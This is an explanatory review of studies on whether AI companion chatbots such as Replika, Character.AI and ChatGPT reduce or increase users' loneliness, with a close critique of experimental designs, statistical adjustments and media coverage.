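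The AI companion clearly did better than nothing, by 11.7 points, though 4.9 of those points arose because people became lonelier when told to sit alone without any device. The experiment is good evidence of short-term relief, but weak evidence that an AI matches a person or beats a video. The test results in the working paper imply that the AI's effect could have been anywhere from about 7 points smaller than the effect of talking to a person to 6 points larger. A 7-point difference is as big as the whole drop in loneliness among people who used the AI. The AI's advantage over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 8.

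A larger experiment with 1,381 people examined why the companion helped. Its three chatbots all ran on GPT-4 but had different instructions. One was a caring companion, another was an assistant that gave no emotional responses, and the last could help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the limited chatbot.

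People also rated how heard they felt, for example whether the chatbot had seen things from their point of view. The companion averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In a statistical model, feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of the 6.6-point gap between the companion and the assistant. People's ratings of the chatbot's performance, such as whether it kept track of the conversation, mattered less.

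This makes feeling heard a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot, not the feeling, and measured the feeling at the same time as loneliness, so someone who left the chat in a good mood might have rated both more favourably. The journal article adds an experiment on two rival explanations, opening up about oneself and distraction, and De Freitas and colleagues conclude that neither is enough on its own to explain the relief.

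### What changed in the abstract

The same team also ran a week-long experiment (study 4 in the working paper, study 3 in the journal). One group chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. A control group rated their loneliness once a day without chatting. The analysis covers the 314 people in the chatbot group and the 362 in the control group who completed all seven days.

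In the working paper's abstract, De Freitas and colleagues wrote that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". In the journal version, they wrote that it "consistently provides momentary reductions in loneliness after use". A reader could take the earlier wording to mean that a week with the chatbot left people less lonely than they would otherwise have been. The later wording means only that people felt less lonely after each chat than just before it.

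The data support only the narrower claim that loneliness is lower after a chat than before it. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before the chats and 30.7 after them, an effect size of −0.20. It also fell over the week in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day with the chatbot and 1.4 points a day without it, so the chatbot does not explain that decline.

The experiment also allows a rough test of whether the relief lasted until the next day. The control group's average score was roughly 36, about 5.5 points higher than the chatbot group's average after chatting and almost the same as that group's average before chatting. People who had used the companion the day before therefore seem to have arrived at the next session about as lonely as people who had never used it. There is no sign of a lasting benefit, but the estimate is imprecise, and a benefit of up to about 4 points would still fit the data.

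### When repeated questions affect the answers

When participants rate their loneliness before and after chatting with a friendly AI, they can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. If they adjust their answers to match, deliberately or not, the result is a demand effect.

Participants in the week-long experiment could guess the direction of the result and much of its size. A separate group of 246 people, who only imagined using the chatbot, predicted that each chat would lower loneliness by 4.4 points, about three-quarters of the 5.9 points that actual users reported. De Freitas and colleagues concluded from the difference that people underestimate the benefit of AI companions.

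The researchers dealt with part of this problem in a final experiment, in which 713 people rated their loneliness only after chatting. The companion group averaged 25.6 and the group with the limited chatbot 36.9, a gap of 11.3 points. A week earlier, when the researchers asked both before and after the chat, the gap between the same two chatbots was 9.6 points. Asking for a rating before the chat therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the effect. But people who are asked about loneliness right after talking to a caring chatbot may still guess the study's purpose.

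Another option is to change the question between measurements. *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* used a different, single-item rating of mood at the end so that participants wouldn't repeat their earlier answers. But this meant the study couldn't calculate how much each person's mood had changed.

Answering the same questions repeatedly can also change people's answers, even without a chatbot. In the week-long experiment, the control group's loneliness fell by 1.4 points a day, or about 8.5 points between the first day and the seventh, a larger drop than a chat produced. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. People may also rate bad feelings lower as they get used to a questionnaire. Either way, if a study had given everyone a chatbot and compared the first day with the last, this drop would have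 looked like an effect of the chatbot.

### Following people for a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed people for much longer, with four surveys four months apart. Hedrih reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot socially in the past four months. Social use could mean regular conversation, companionship, or advice on life decisions.

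The researchers measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed:

| Measure | Did lonelier people use chatbots more later? | Did people who used chatbots more become lonelier later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

These results come from lagged prediction, which uses answers from one survey to predict answers in the next. Suppose two people are equally isolated in January, but one uses a chatbot for company more often. If, across many such pairs, the heavier user tends to be more isolated in May, chatbot use predicts later isolation. Because the people compared were equally isolated in January, this method guards against the simplest form of selection, in which isolated people were already using chatbots more.

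According to Dunn, the split arises because the broader measure captures a stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatting would not easily change, while emotional isolation varies more. This is plausible, and it would make the single question better at detecting a small effect.

Measurement error could produce the same split without any effect of chatbots. If one question captures January's loneliness only roughly, adjusting for the answer leaves some real loneliness unaccounted for. Chatbot use then acts as a second clue to how lonely people already were. For example, assume that:

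- chatbot use has no effect on loneliness
- use correlates at 0.3 with how lonely people really are
- real loneliness in one survey correlates at 0.8 with real loneliness in the next
- 60% of the variation in answers reflects real differences in loneliness, and the rest is noise

The analysis would still find people 0.08 standard deviations lonelier for each standard deviation of earlier chatbot use. With a better measure, where 90% of the variation is real, this false link would shrink to about 0.02. The false link would therefore be easier to detect on a single question than on a broad scale, which is the pattern in the table. This is a reason not to treat the single-item result as an established effect, although the calculation doesn't show that a false link produced it.

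Folk and Dunn also asked about major events that could affect both loneliness and chatbot use, such as moves and breakups, but a friendship that slowly fades might not count as an event. With a four-month gap between measurements, the study would also miss effects that come and go within days.

Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they did not test a prediction fixed in advance. When researchers can choose among several measures and models after seeing the data, some links will appear by chance. A new study that committed to the same question and analysis beforehand would be a much stronger test.

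Another lagged study, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed students three times over a short period. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations later, which predicted more loneliness. As in the year-long study, the researchers warn against reading these predictions as proof of cause.

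### Is the relief real but brief?

Chatbots may help for a short while but do harm over time, which would reconcile these findings. Folk (2025), in *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings of social connection?*, suggests that AI companions may be "social junk food". Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that feeling good in the moment doesn't make chatbots "great over the long term". There is much better evidence that the relief is brief than that regular use makes people lonelier.

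Brief relief can explain why people feel better after every chat but score no better weeks later. Suppose each daily chat lowers loneliness by 6 points and the relief lasts two hours. The two hours are invented, because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness only straight after a chat and before the next day's. Averaged over 16 waking hours, the benefit would be:

6 × 2 / 16 = 0.75 points

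The standard deviation in the week-long experiment was about 30 points, so this effect is only 0.025 standard deviations. Fréget and colleagues planned the French trial to detect effects of about 0.06 standard deviations, and the Canadian trial, with 296 students, could detect only much larger ones. Both trials could easily miss a benefit that people notice every day.

Brief relief is also consistent with many users' enthusiasm. In the working paper, Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for other reviews. People can sincerely praise an app that comforts them at night even if they are just as lonely the next morning.

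However, relief that wears off should leave people where they started, so something else must explain why the French participants ended up lonelier.

Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues suggested that daily conversations about personal matters might encourage people to dwell on their problems, or that the AI might take the place of other people. Participants did eat more dinners alone, which fits the second possibility, but people who feel worse for another reason may also stay in. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they couldn't check whether people had dwelt on their problems.

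The French trial is the stronger evidence that chatbot use can cause harm, because it assigned people at random. But it lasted only 28 days, so it can't show whether the added loneliness would grow with further use, level off, or disappear when people stop. Folk and Dunn followed people long enough to look for lasting harm, but didn't assign them at random.

A small lasting harm could matter more than the relief. In the example above, a constant one-point rise in loneliness would outweigh a 6-point drop that lasts two hours a day. Such a harm might also take time to appear, if a chatbot replaces human contact only gradually. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is consistent with this, because the difference in daily social interactions between the two groups widened over the two weeks.

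## How much people use chatbots, and who becomes a heavy user

In several studies, the heaviest chatbot users fare worst, as we'd expect if chatbots harm people by gradually replacing their friends. But loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more, and researchers who only observe how much people choose to use a chatbot have trouble telling the two explanations apart.

Heavy emotional use is unusual, at least for general-purpose assistants. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) found that most ChatGPT users in its sample had neutral or task-oriented conversations, while a small group of heavy users often had emotional ones. The 10% of people who used ChatGPT most were more dependent on it and socialised less. An average across all users would be a poor guide to this group.

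### Five minutes a day with ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on heavy use comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. They were 40 on average, about half were women, and most had never used an AI companion.

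The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode and a type of conversation. People either typed, talked to a voice with a professional manner, or talked to a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. For the type of conversation, one group could discuss anything, another got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the third got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. All nine combinations involved ChatGPT.

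At the end of the study, the researchers compared loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). They also estimated how many minutes each person had spent chatting. They didn't count messages because people often put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time aloud.

| Assigned condition | Average use per day |
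|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 minutes |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes |
| Open-ended conversation | 6.02 minutes |
| Personal conversation | 5.12 minutes |
| Non-personal conversation | 4.92 minutes |

Participants in the MIT trial used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial. Individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28 minutes a day. The earlier study of heavy ChatGPT and Replika users admitted only people who used their chatbot for more than three hours a week, about 26 minutes a day, so the most active person in the MIT trial would barely have qualified. A "heavy user" in the MIT trial might be someone who chatted for 12 minutes a day, so we can learn little from its results about people who spend their evenings with a companion chatbot.

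The differences in use are also hard to interpret because everyone was told to chat for at least five minutes. The time people spent therefore depends on how diligently they followed instructions as well as how enthusiastic they were about the chatbot. Someone who averaged three minutes often fell short of the minimum, and someone who averaged six may just have been doing what was asked.

Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues suggest holidays or the season as other explanations, and answering the same questions again could also have contributed. The trial is much better suited to comparing voice with text, or personal with impersonal topics.

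### Two versions of the same trial

Fang and colleagues have published two different accounts of those comparisons. In the March 2025 version, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, after the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting. These advantages faded among heavier users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

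The abstract of the October 2025 revision reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The remaining finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

Both versions use the same 981 participants, but the main analysis differs. The March version adjusted for people's starting scores, age, gender and daily use. In the October version, which no longer adjusted for daily use, neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness or socialising. People assigned to personal conversations still reported lower emotional dependence, although the wording of the abstract suggests otherwise.

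The revised result doesn't show that voice and text are equivalent. About 327 people used each mode, and starting loneliness predicted final loneliness very well, so the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed one of 0.05.

### How adjusting for use can create an effect

The assigned conditions changed how long people chatted, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can make an effect appear where none exists. Adjusting for age doesn't carry this risk, because the treatment can't change a person's age.

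In an invented example, half the participants are lonely. They chat for longer than the others, and everyone chats for two minutes longer by voice than by text. Neither the voice nor the extra time affects anyone's loneliness.

| | Minutes by text | Minutes by voice | Loneliness score in either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Other people | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The average loneliness score is 2.5 for both text and voice, so a simple comparison correctly finds no effect. But among people who chat for six minutes, those who type are all lonely and score 3, while those who speak are all in the other group and score 2. Researchers who adjusted for use would instead conclude that voice lowers loneliness by one point.

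Economists call this kind of adjustment a bad control. Fréget and colleagues use the term in the plan for the French trial to explain why an analysis that adjusts for work-related AI use would be secondary.

The March results fit this explanation well. Voice users chatted longer than people who typed, so adjusting for use would make voice look better than it was. People given personal topics chatted less than those who could talk about anything, so the same adjustment would make personal conversations look worse for loneliness. Both differences appeared in the March version, and neither was significant once the researchers stopped adjusting for use.

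By contrast, adjusting for conversation length can't have created the finding on dependence. People with personal topics had shorter conversations, so the adjustment would have made them look more dependent, yet they came out as less dependent. This fits with the finding surviving in the revised version. It is still only one significant result among many comparisons. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of chatting, so the analysis would miss any dependence that had formed by then.

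If researchers don't adjust for time spent, they measure the overall effect of giving people a voice chatbot, including the effect of any extra time they spend using it. A designer might instead want to know whether a minute of speaking is better than a minute of typing. To find out, researchers would need to assign both the mode and the number of minutes.

The March claim that the benefits of voice faded with heavy use has the same weakness. It compares people who chose to speak for a long time with people who chose to type for that long. Random assignment made the voice and text groups similar overall, but not their heaviest users. Perhaps anyone might chat aloud for 15 minutes, while only someone with a lot on their mind would type for 15 minutes.

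### Why heavy users may be lonelier

In both versions, heavier users fared worse, and this is the result that reached the public. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". But according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily causes harm.

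The trial's design supports the cautious reading. OpenAI described the trial as a way to gain causal insight into product features and types of usage. It can provide this for the mode and the topic, because the researchers assigned them. But participants chose how much to chat, so the evidence on amount of use is observational, even though the trial was randomised.

There is also direct evidence of selection. In Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, people who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more.

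Fang and colleagues did adjust for how lonely people were at the start. But as in the year-long survey, errors in the questionnaire could leave part of a false link in place. To see how much a fairly good questionnaire would leave, suppose that:

- real loneliness has a variance of 1 (the standard deviation squared) and doesn't change during the study
- use also has a variance of 1, correlates at 0.3 with real loneliness, and has no effect on it
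- the starting questionnaire adds random error with a variance of 0.25, so 80% of the variation in answers reflects real differences

Without any adjustment, people who use the chatbot one standard deviation more are 0.3 points lonelier. Adjusting for real loneliness would bring this down to zero. Researchers have only the questionnaire, and adjusting for its answers gives:

usage coefficient = (0.3 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25 − 0.3²) = 0.075 / 1.16 = 0.065

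The adjustment removes most of the false link but leaves about a fifth of it. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise without removing the rest, so a harmless chatbot becomes more likely to show a statistically significant "harm".

In the March version, the corresponding coefficient for loneliness was 0.03. If this is in standard deviations, it is smaller than the false link in the example. The comparison is a little unfair because the trial's questionnaire seems to have been more accurate than the example's. Starting loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.88 in the trial, compared with 0.78 in the example. But even if the example's measurement error were reduced to match the trial's, a correlation of about 0.25 between real loneliness and chatbot use could produce a coefficient of 0.03 without any harm from the chatbot.

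The link with emotional dependence was stronger, at 0.10. Measurement error alone could produce that link only if dependence and use correlated at about 0.4. That would be high for most pairs of traits, but less so for these two, since people who feel they need a chatbot will naturally use it more.

Loneliness can also change during the study. If someone's partner leaves in the second week, they may become lonelier and start talking to ChatGPT more. This is reverse causation, and even a perfect questionnaire on the first day can't account for it. Suppose real loneliness shifts over the month with a variance of 0.1, and these shifts correlate at only 0.1 with use. With the other assumptions as before, but no measurement error, the analysis would find:

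usage coefficient = (0.1 × √0.1) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.035

Researchers could measure how much each person's loneliness changed instead of adjusting for their starting level. In the first example, this would correctly estimate zero effect, because real loneliness is stable and the errors in the questionnaire are unrelated to use. It would fail in the second example, where the change in loneliness causes people to chat more.

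### Replika users on Reddit

The largest attempt to follow companion users through such changes relies on what they wrote on Reddit. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan and colleagues identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" in the product's main forum, and collected everything they had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum.

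They compared these users with three other groups: people active in forums about assistants such as ChatGPT, people active in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals but never about AI. The last two groups help separate any effect of AI companions from the effects of a general interest in technology or of changes across Reddit.

To make the groups more alike, the researchers estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often they posted, the words they used, and how often their earlier posts expressed loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. They then compared people with similar estimates, called propensity scores. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people in the voice assistant group, and between 5,849 and 6,770 in each of two other comparison groups. Matching reduced the largest difference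 between the groups on these characteristics from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.23. That is just inside the study's limit of 0.25, but larger than many of the effects that chatbot trials try to detect.

The table shows how Replika users' language differed from that of each matched group. Computer models classified the posts.

| What the posts expressed | Compared with users of other chatbots | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
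|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5%, not significant | +15% |
| Anxiety | +2%, not significant | −20% | +10%, not significant |
| Attention to other people | +10% | +13% | +13% |

Yuan and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change among Replika users with the change in each other group. Loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts all rose more among Replika users than in any other group. Some other results depended on the method. For example, the first analysis found a 20% lower rate of anxiety among Replika users than among voice assistant users, but the second found no significant difference.

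The large percentage increases in loneliness involve a small share of posts. The second analysis found that the share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 more than in the other groups, apparently in percentage points. A doubling could therefore mean that about one more post in 200 expressed loneliness.

It is also unclear how much the Replika users changed. The study reports a change in loneliness of 0.03 for them and of −0.43, −0.47 and −0.30 for the three comparison groups. If these are proportional changes, as the percentages in the table suggest, Replika users expressed loneliness only 3% more often than before, while the comparison groups expressed it 30% to 47% less often. Most of the difference between Replika users and the other groups would then come from the decline in the other groups.

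Companions might have prevented Replika users from recovering in the same way, but matching alone could also produce the pattern. To match a lonely Replika user, researchers need a film fan who posted about loneliness unusually often. Some film fans will fit because they are lonely people, and others because they had a bad year. Those who had a bad year will tend to return to normal the following year, even if Replika has no effect on anyone. As with the questionnaires, a noisy measure of loneliness makes two groups look more alike than they are.

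Difference-in-differences removes any stable difference between the groups, such as a tendency to be lonely, but it can't remove the effect of events in Replika users' lives around the time they join. One man interviewed for the study had lost his partner and built a companion that resembled her. Bereavements and breakups could explain both why people became interested in Replika and why their later posts were sadder. Matching on earlier posts helps only if people had already written about what was coming.

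The timing is also uncertain because the study counts from a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may come months after they installed the app. Some may have joined the forum because something had gone wrong, such as the removal of erotic role-play in early 2023. Joining a forum about companions could also lead people to write more about loneliness even if they feel no lonelier.

Even if matching had removed all of these differences, the study would estimate the effect of becoming a Replika user who posts about the app. The study doesn't measure how much each person used Replika, so it can't show whether two hours a day is worse than ten minutes.

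### What would identify a dose effect

Researchers would have to assign different amounts of use at random to measure the effect of amount, but most trials set a single amount. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships, but this result doesn't rule out a benefit or harm from using one for an hour a day.

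In a French trial, Fréget and colleagues found that instructing people to have daily personal conversations with AI substantially raised their social and emotional use of it, along with their loneliness. Selection can't explain this result, provided dropout didn't differ between the groups.

But the trial compared only two instructions, so it can't show how the effect changes as use increases. Researchers could divide the effect on loneliness by the extra days of conversation to estimate the effect per day. For example, using invented numbers, if the instruction added 12 days of personal conversation and raised loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations, each day would add 0.005. Researchers would have to assume that the instruction affected people only through the number of days, and that each extra day had the same effect. They would also have to rely on participants' own count of the days.

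The MIT trial provides weaker evidence. Participants assigned to the engaging voice used the chatbot 1.8 minutes more a day than those assigned to text, but their loneliness did not differ significantly. Two extra minutes a day may therefore have little effect, although a benefit from hearing a voice could have offset harm from the extra time.

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned the length of a break from AI, which also differs from assigning amounts of use. The longer break helped people more if they had older ChatGPT accounts, but its benefit didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. If other studies find the same, minutes per day may be the wrong measure of dose, and researchers should pay more attention to months or years of use.

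None of these trials assigned people to several different amounts of chatbot use. A future trial might ask random groups to chat for 0, 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day. It would need at least three amounts, because the effect may not follow a straight line. If 5 minutes a day eased loneliness and 60 minutes deepened it, a trial that tested only one amount could find a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on the amount. Some people would ignore their instructions, but the researchers would still have to compare the groups as assigned, because sorting people by how much they actually chatted would reintroduce selection bias.

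Such a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations between two amounts of chatbot use. It would need about 350 per group if starting loneliness predicted final loneliness as well as it did in the MIT trial. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 17,400 people per group, or about 3,900 if starting loneliness were that predictive.

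Yuan and colleagues argue that random assignment is neither practical nor ethical for a technology as personal as an AI companion. The French trial shows that asking ordinary adults to talk to a chatbot every day is practical. The ethical objection is more serious for heavy use, because few ethics committees would let researchers tell lonely people to spend two hours a day with a simulated partner.

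Researchers could avoid this by recruiting people who already use a companion for two hours a day and want to cut down, then randomly assigning them to a daily limit of 90, 60 or 30 minutes, or to no limit for now. The results would apply only to people willing to cut down, and reducing use may not simply reverse the effects of increasing it. But the trial would test how the amount of use affects the heaviest users, without asking anyone to use a companion more.

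## Which users gain and which are harmed

Even a trial that compared several amounts of use would report an average for each amount, and an hour a day could help one person and harm another. Much of the debate about who benefits concerns isolated people. The social compensation hypothesis holds that they gain the most, because a chatbot gives them company they can't get elsewhere. If chatbots instead replace human relationships without providing the same benefits, as the social substitution hypothesis holds, isolated people may lose the most because they have the least contact to spare.

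Chatbots could plausibly harm isolated people either less or more than sociable people. Someone who sees one friend a month has little human contact for a chatbot to displace, but losing that one visit could hurt them more than skipping one dinner in ten would hurt a sociable person.

To choose between the hypotheses, researchers need to know whether chatbots change well-being differently for isolated people than for others. Showing that isolated people use chatbots more, or that isolated users feel worse than other users, isn't enough. Isolated users could feel worse and still benefit most, just as hospital patients are sicker than most people but may benefit most from hospitals.

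### Companionship use among Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Their paper, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. They measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions, on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging.

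The researchers identified companionship use in three ways, and each time it went with lower well-being among people who used chatbots equally intensively.

| Measure of companionship use | Who it covers | Difference in well-being (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Named companionship as their main purpose | 11.8% of users | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) |
| Described the chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of users | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) |
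| Share of donated chats that involved companionship | 237 people who donated chats | −0.27 per standard deviation (−0.46 to −0.09) |

The differences appear to be in points on the well-being scale. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the first gap is roughly 0.36 standard deviations. That gap shrinks to −0.22 in a model that adjusts for the size of people's social networks but not for how intensively they use chatbots.

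The donated chats are the weakest of the three measures. A regression in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* found that donors were more willing to disclose personal matters than other participants, used chatbots less intensively and had lower well-being. The researchers corrected for who donated using age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, but not willingness to disclose, intensity of use or well-being.

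Intensity is easy to misread. Only one of the seven questions in the intensity score asks about time spent. Others ask whether people are proud to use chatbots, or would be sorry to lose them. Across all users, well-being was 0.27 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap between companionship users and others was wider among more intense users, with an interaction of −0.31. An interaction measures how much one association changes with another variable. Here it gives:

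- users with other main purposes: 0.30 points higher well-being per standard deviation of intensity
- users who mainly wanted companionship: 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

The most intense companionship users were about as well off as the least intense ones. The gap between companionship users and other users widened with intensity because, among the other users, more intense users had higher well-being.

The pattern is clearer for self-disclosure. Each standard deviation increase in willingness to share personal matters was associated with well-being 0.30 points lower among people who mainly wanted companionship, and 0.08 points higher among other users. The lower well-being may partly reflect that people in distress have more distressing things to share. Emotional distress was the most common topic in the high-disclosure conversations, at 60.8%.

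Neither interaction was significant when the researchers classified people by how they described their chatbot. The two findings therefore depend on about 133 people who chose companionship from a short list of purposes.

### Whether isolated users fared worse

The survey asked how many relatives and friends people felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. People with smaller networks were only slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The share who did so fell by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in network size, from roughly 15% among people with small networks to 9% among those with large ones.

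The hypotheses differ on whether companionship use was associated with a larger gap in well-being among people with small networks. The estimated interaction between companionship use and network size was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.28. If we treat the average gap of −0.22 as exact, the gap for someone whose network is one standard deviation smaller than average would be about −0.29, but it could be anywhere from −0.08, which is almost no gap, to −0.50, which is more than twice the average.

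Zhang and colleagues concluded that there was no meaningful interaction, partly because of an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter. The reported statistics suggest that this test was lenient. The estimate was 0.65 standard errors above zero and 3.15 below the test's upper limit, so the limit was 3.8 standard errors above zero, or about 0.4 points. An effect that size would equal most of the 0.49-point benefit associated with a larger network.

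The researchers did find a significant interaction (−0.11) between network size and overall intensity. The table shows well-being predicted from their coefficients, relative to a user who is average on both. "Small" and "low" mean one standard deviation below average, and "large" and "high" mean one standard deviation above.

| | Low intensity | High intensity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.87 | −0.15 | +0.72 |
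| Large network | +0.37 | +0.65 | +0.28 |

Among low-intensity chatbot users, people with large social networks score 1.24 points higher than people with small ones. Among high-intensity users, the gap is 0.80 points. Zhang and colleagues see this as consistent with substitution, since heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friends. But the gap narrows because people with small networks score much higher when they use chatbots intensively, which fits compensation at least as well. The survey took place at one time, so it can't establish either explanation. Isolated people who are in good spirits may be more enthusiastic about their chatbots.

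### What the press made of it

Stanford HAI's article on the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), presents the associations as effects. It also states that intense use among people with small networks was correlated with poor well-being. People with small networks scored low on well-being overall, but in the published model the intense users among them scored higher than the rest. The article puts the number of people who donated chats at 244, while the paper and its supplement give 237.

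The claim became stronger as others repeated it. OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes chatbots "whose use has directly led to psychological harm". The subtitle of *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* links heavy use to lower well-being, although the overall association between intensity of use and well-being was positive.

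The survey supports a narrower claim, that Character.AI users who used it for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. Zhang and colleagues list reverse causation as a limitation, because unhappy people may seek companionship from chatbots. They also don't analyse loneliness separately in their main models, because it is one of six questions in the well-being score.

### Wanting company and seeing a chatbot as humanlike

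Random assignment prevents the bias that arises when unhappy people choose to use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano compared Replika with word games over three weeks and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health among the 155 of 183 participants who finished. The Replika group expressed a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, at about 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5 compared with 1.5 in the games group, but the difference was no longer significant by day 21.

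Guingrich and Graziano then asked which users felt affected. People who wanted company more at the start of the study tended to see Replika as more humanlike, for example by attributing feelings or consciousness to it (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness at the start did not predict this (0.03). Those who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported a greater impact on their social lives (0.52). In a statistical model, seeing Replika as humanlike accounted for a little over half of the association between wanting company and perceived impact.

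The impact in that path is self-reported. Participants rated Replika's effect on their social interactions, and on their relationships with family or friends, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). The researchers then measured how far each answer was from the neutral 4, so someone who answered 7 to both questions and someone who answered 1 to both would each score 3.

When Guingrich and Graziano kept the direction of the effects, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more positive effects, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.71. But seeing it as humanlike was not significantly related to their scores on the separate social health questionnaire. Users may have noticed benefits that the questionnaire didn't capture, or people who like a chatbot may also rate it generously. In the games group, people who saw the word games as more humanlike also reported more social impact from them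 (a correlation of 0.33), which offers some support for the second explanation.

The researchers also tested whether vulnerable people felt more affected. They split the Replika group into 31 people who were more vulnerable and 47 who were less vulnerable, based on mental health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism. The two subgroups did not differ significantly in perceived impact.

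This is weak evidence that vulnerability doesn't matter. With so few people, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.65 standard deviations. The test also did not distinguish feeling helped from feeling harmed, so it would have missed a pattern in which vulnerable people felt harmed and others felt helped by the same amount. It compared opinions within the Replika group, not the effect of Replika on loneliness in each subgroup.

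The participants also had not sought out a companion. Four weeks after the study, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 word game players. A vulnerable person who is paid to try Replika and then drops it may differ greatly from one who downloads it after a breakup.

### Age, attachment style and motive

Age could matter because teenagers are still learning how to form relationships, while older people may have lost relationships they once had. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a Common Sense Media estimate that 52% of US teenagers interact with AI companions. But the MIT and OpenAI trial excluded people under 18, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. Among the adults in the Character.AI survey, age did not predict who used chatbots mainly for companionship.

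Comparing these two trials doesn't isolate the effect of age either, because they also differed in product and comparison condition. The talking robot in Tokyo helped lonely people in their eighties, while the chatbot gave Canadian students no advantage over a journal.

There is more theory than evidence about how attachment style affects outcomes. Guingrich and Graziano cite a 2016 experiment in which attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about being abandoned or unloved, was a better predictor than loneliness of seeing objects as humanlike. In the MIT trial, people with stronger attachment tendencies ended up lonelier, but that analysis was exploratory. Anxiously attached people might bond with a chatbot more readily, but a stronger bond could bring more comfort, more dependence or both.

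The evidence on motive is better because Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to a human or an AI partner. They found that the AI did better only among those who had asked for one. Motive is harder to identify in surveys. Nearly half of the Character.AI users who did not name companionship as their main purpose still described their chatbot in companionship terms. For example, someone who opens the app for a fantasy adventure may end up talking about a parent's illness.

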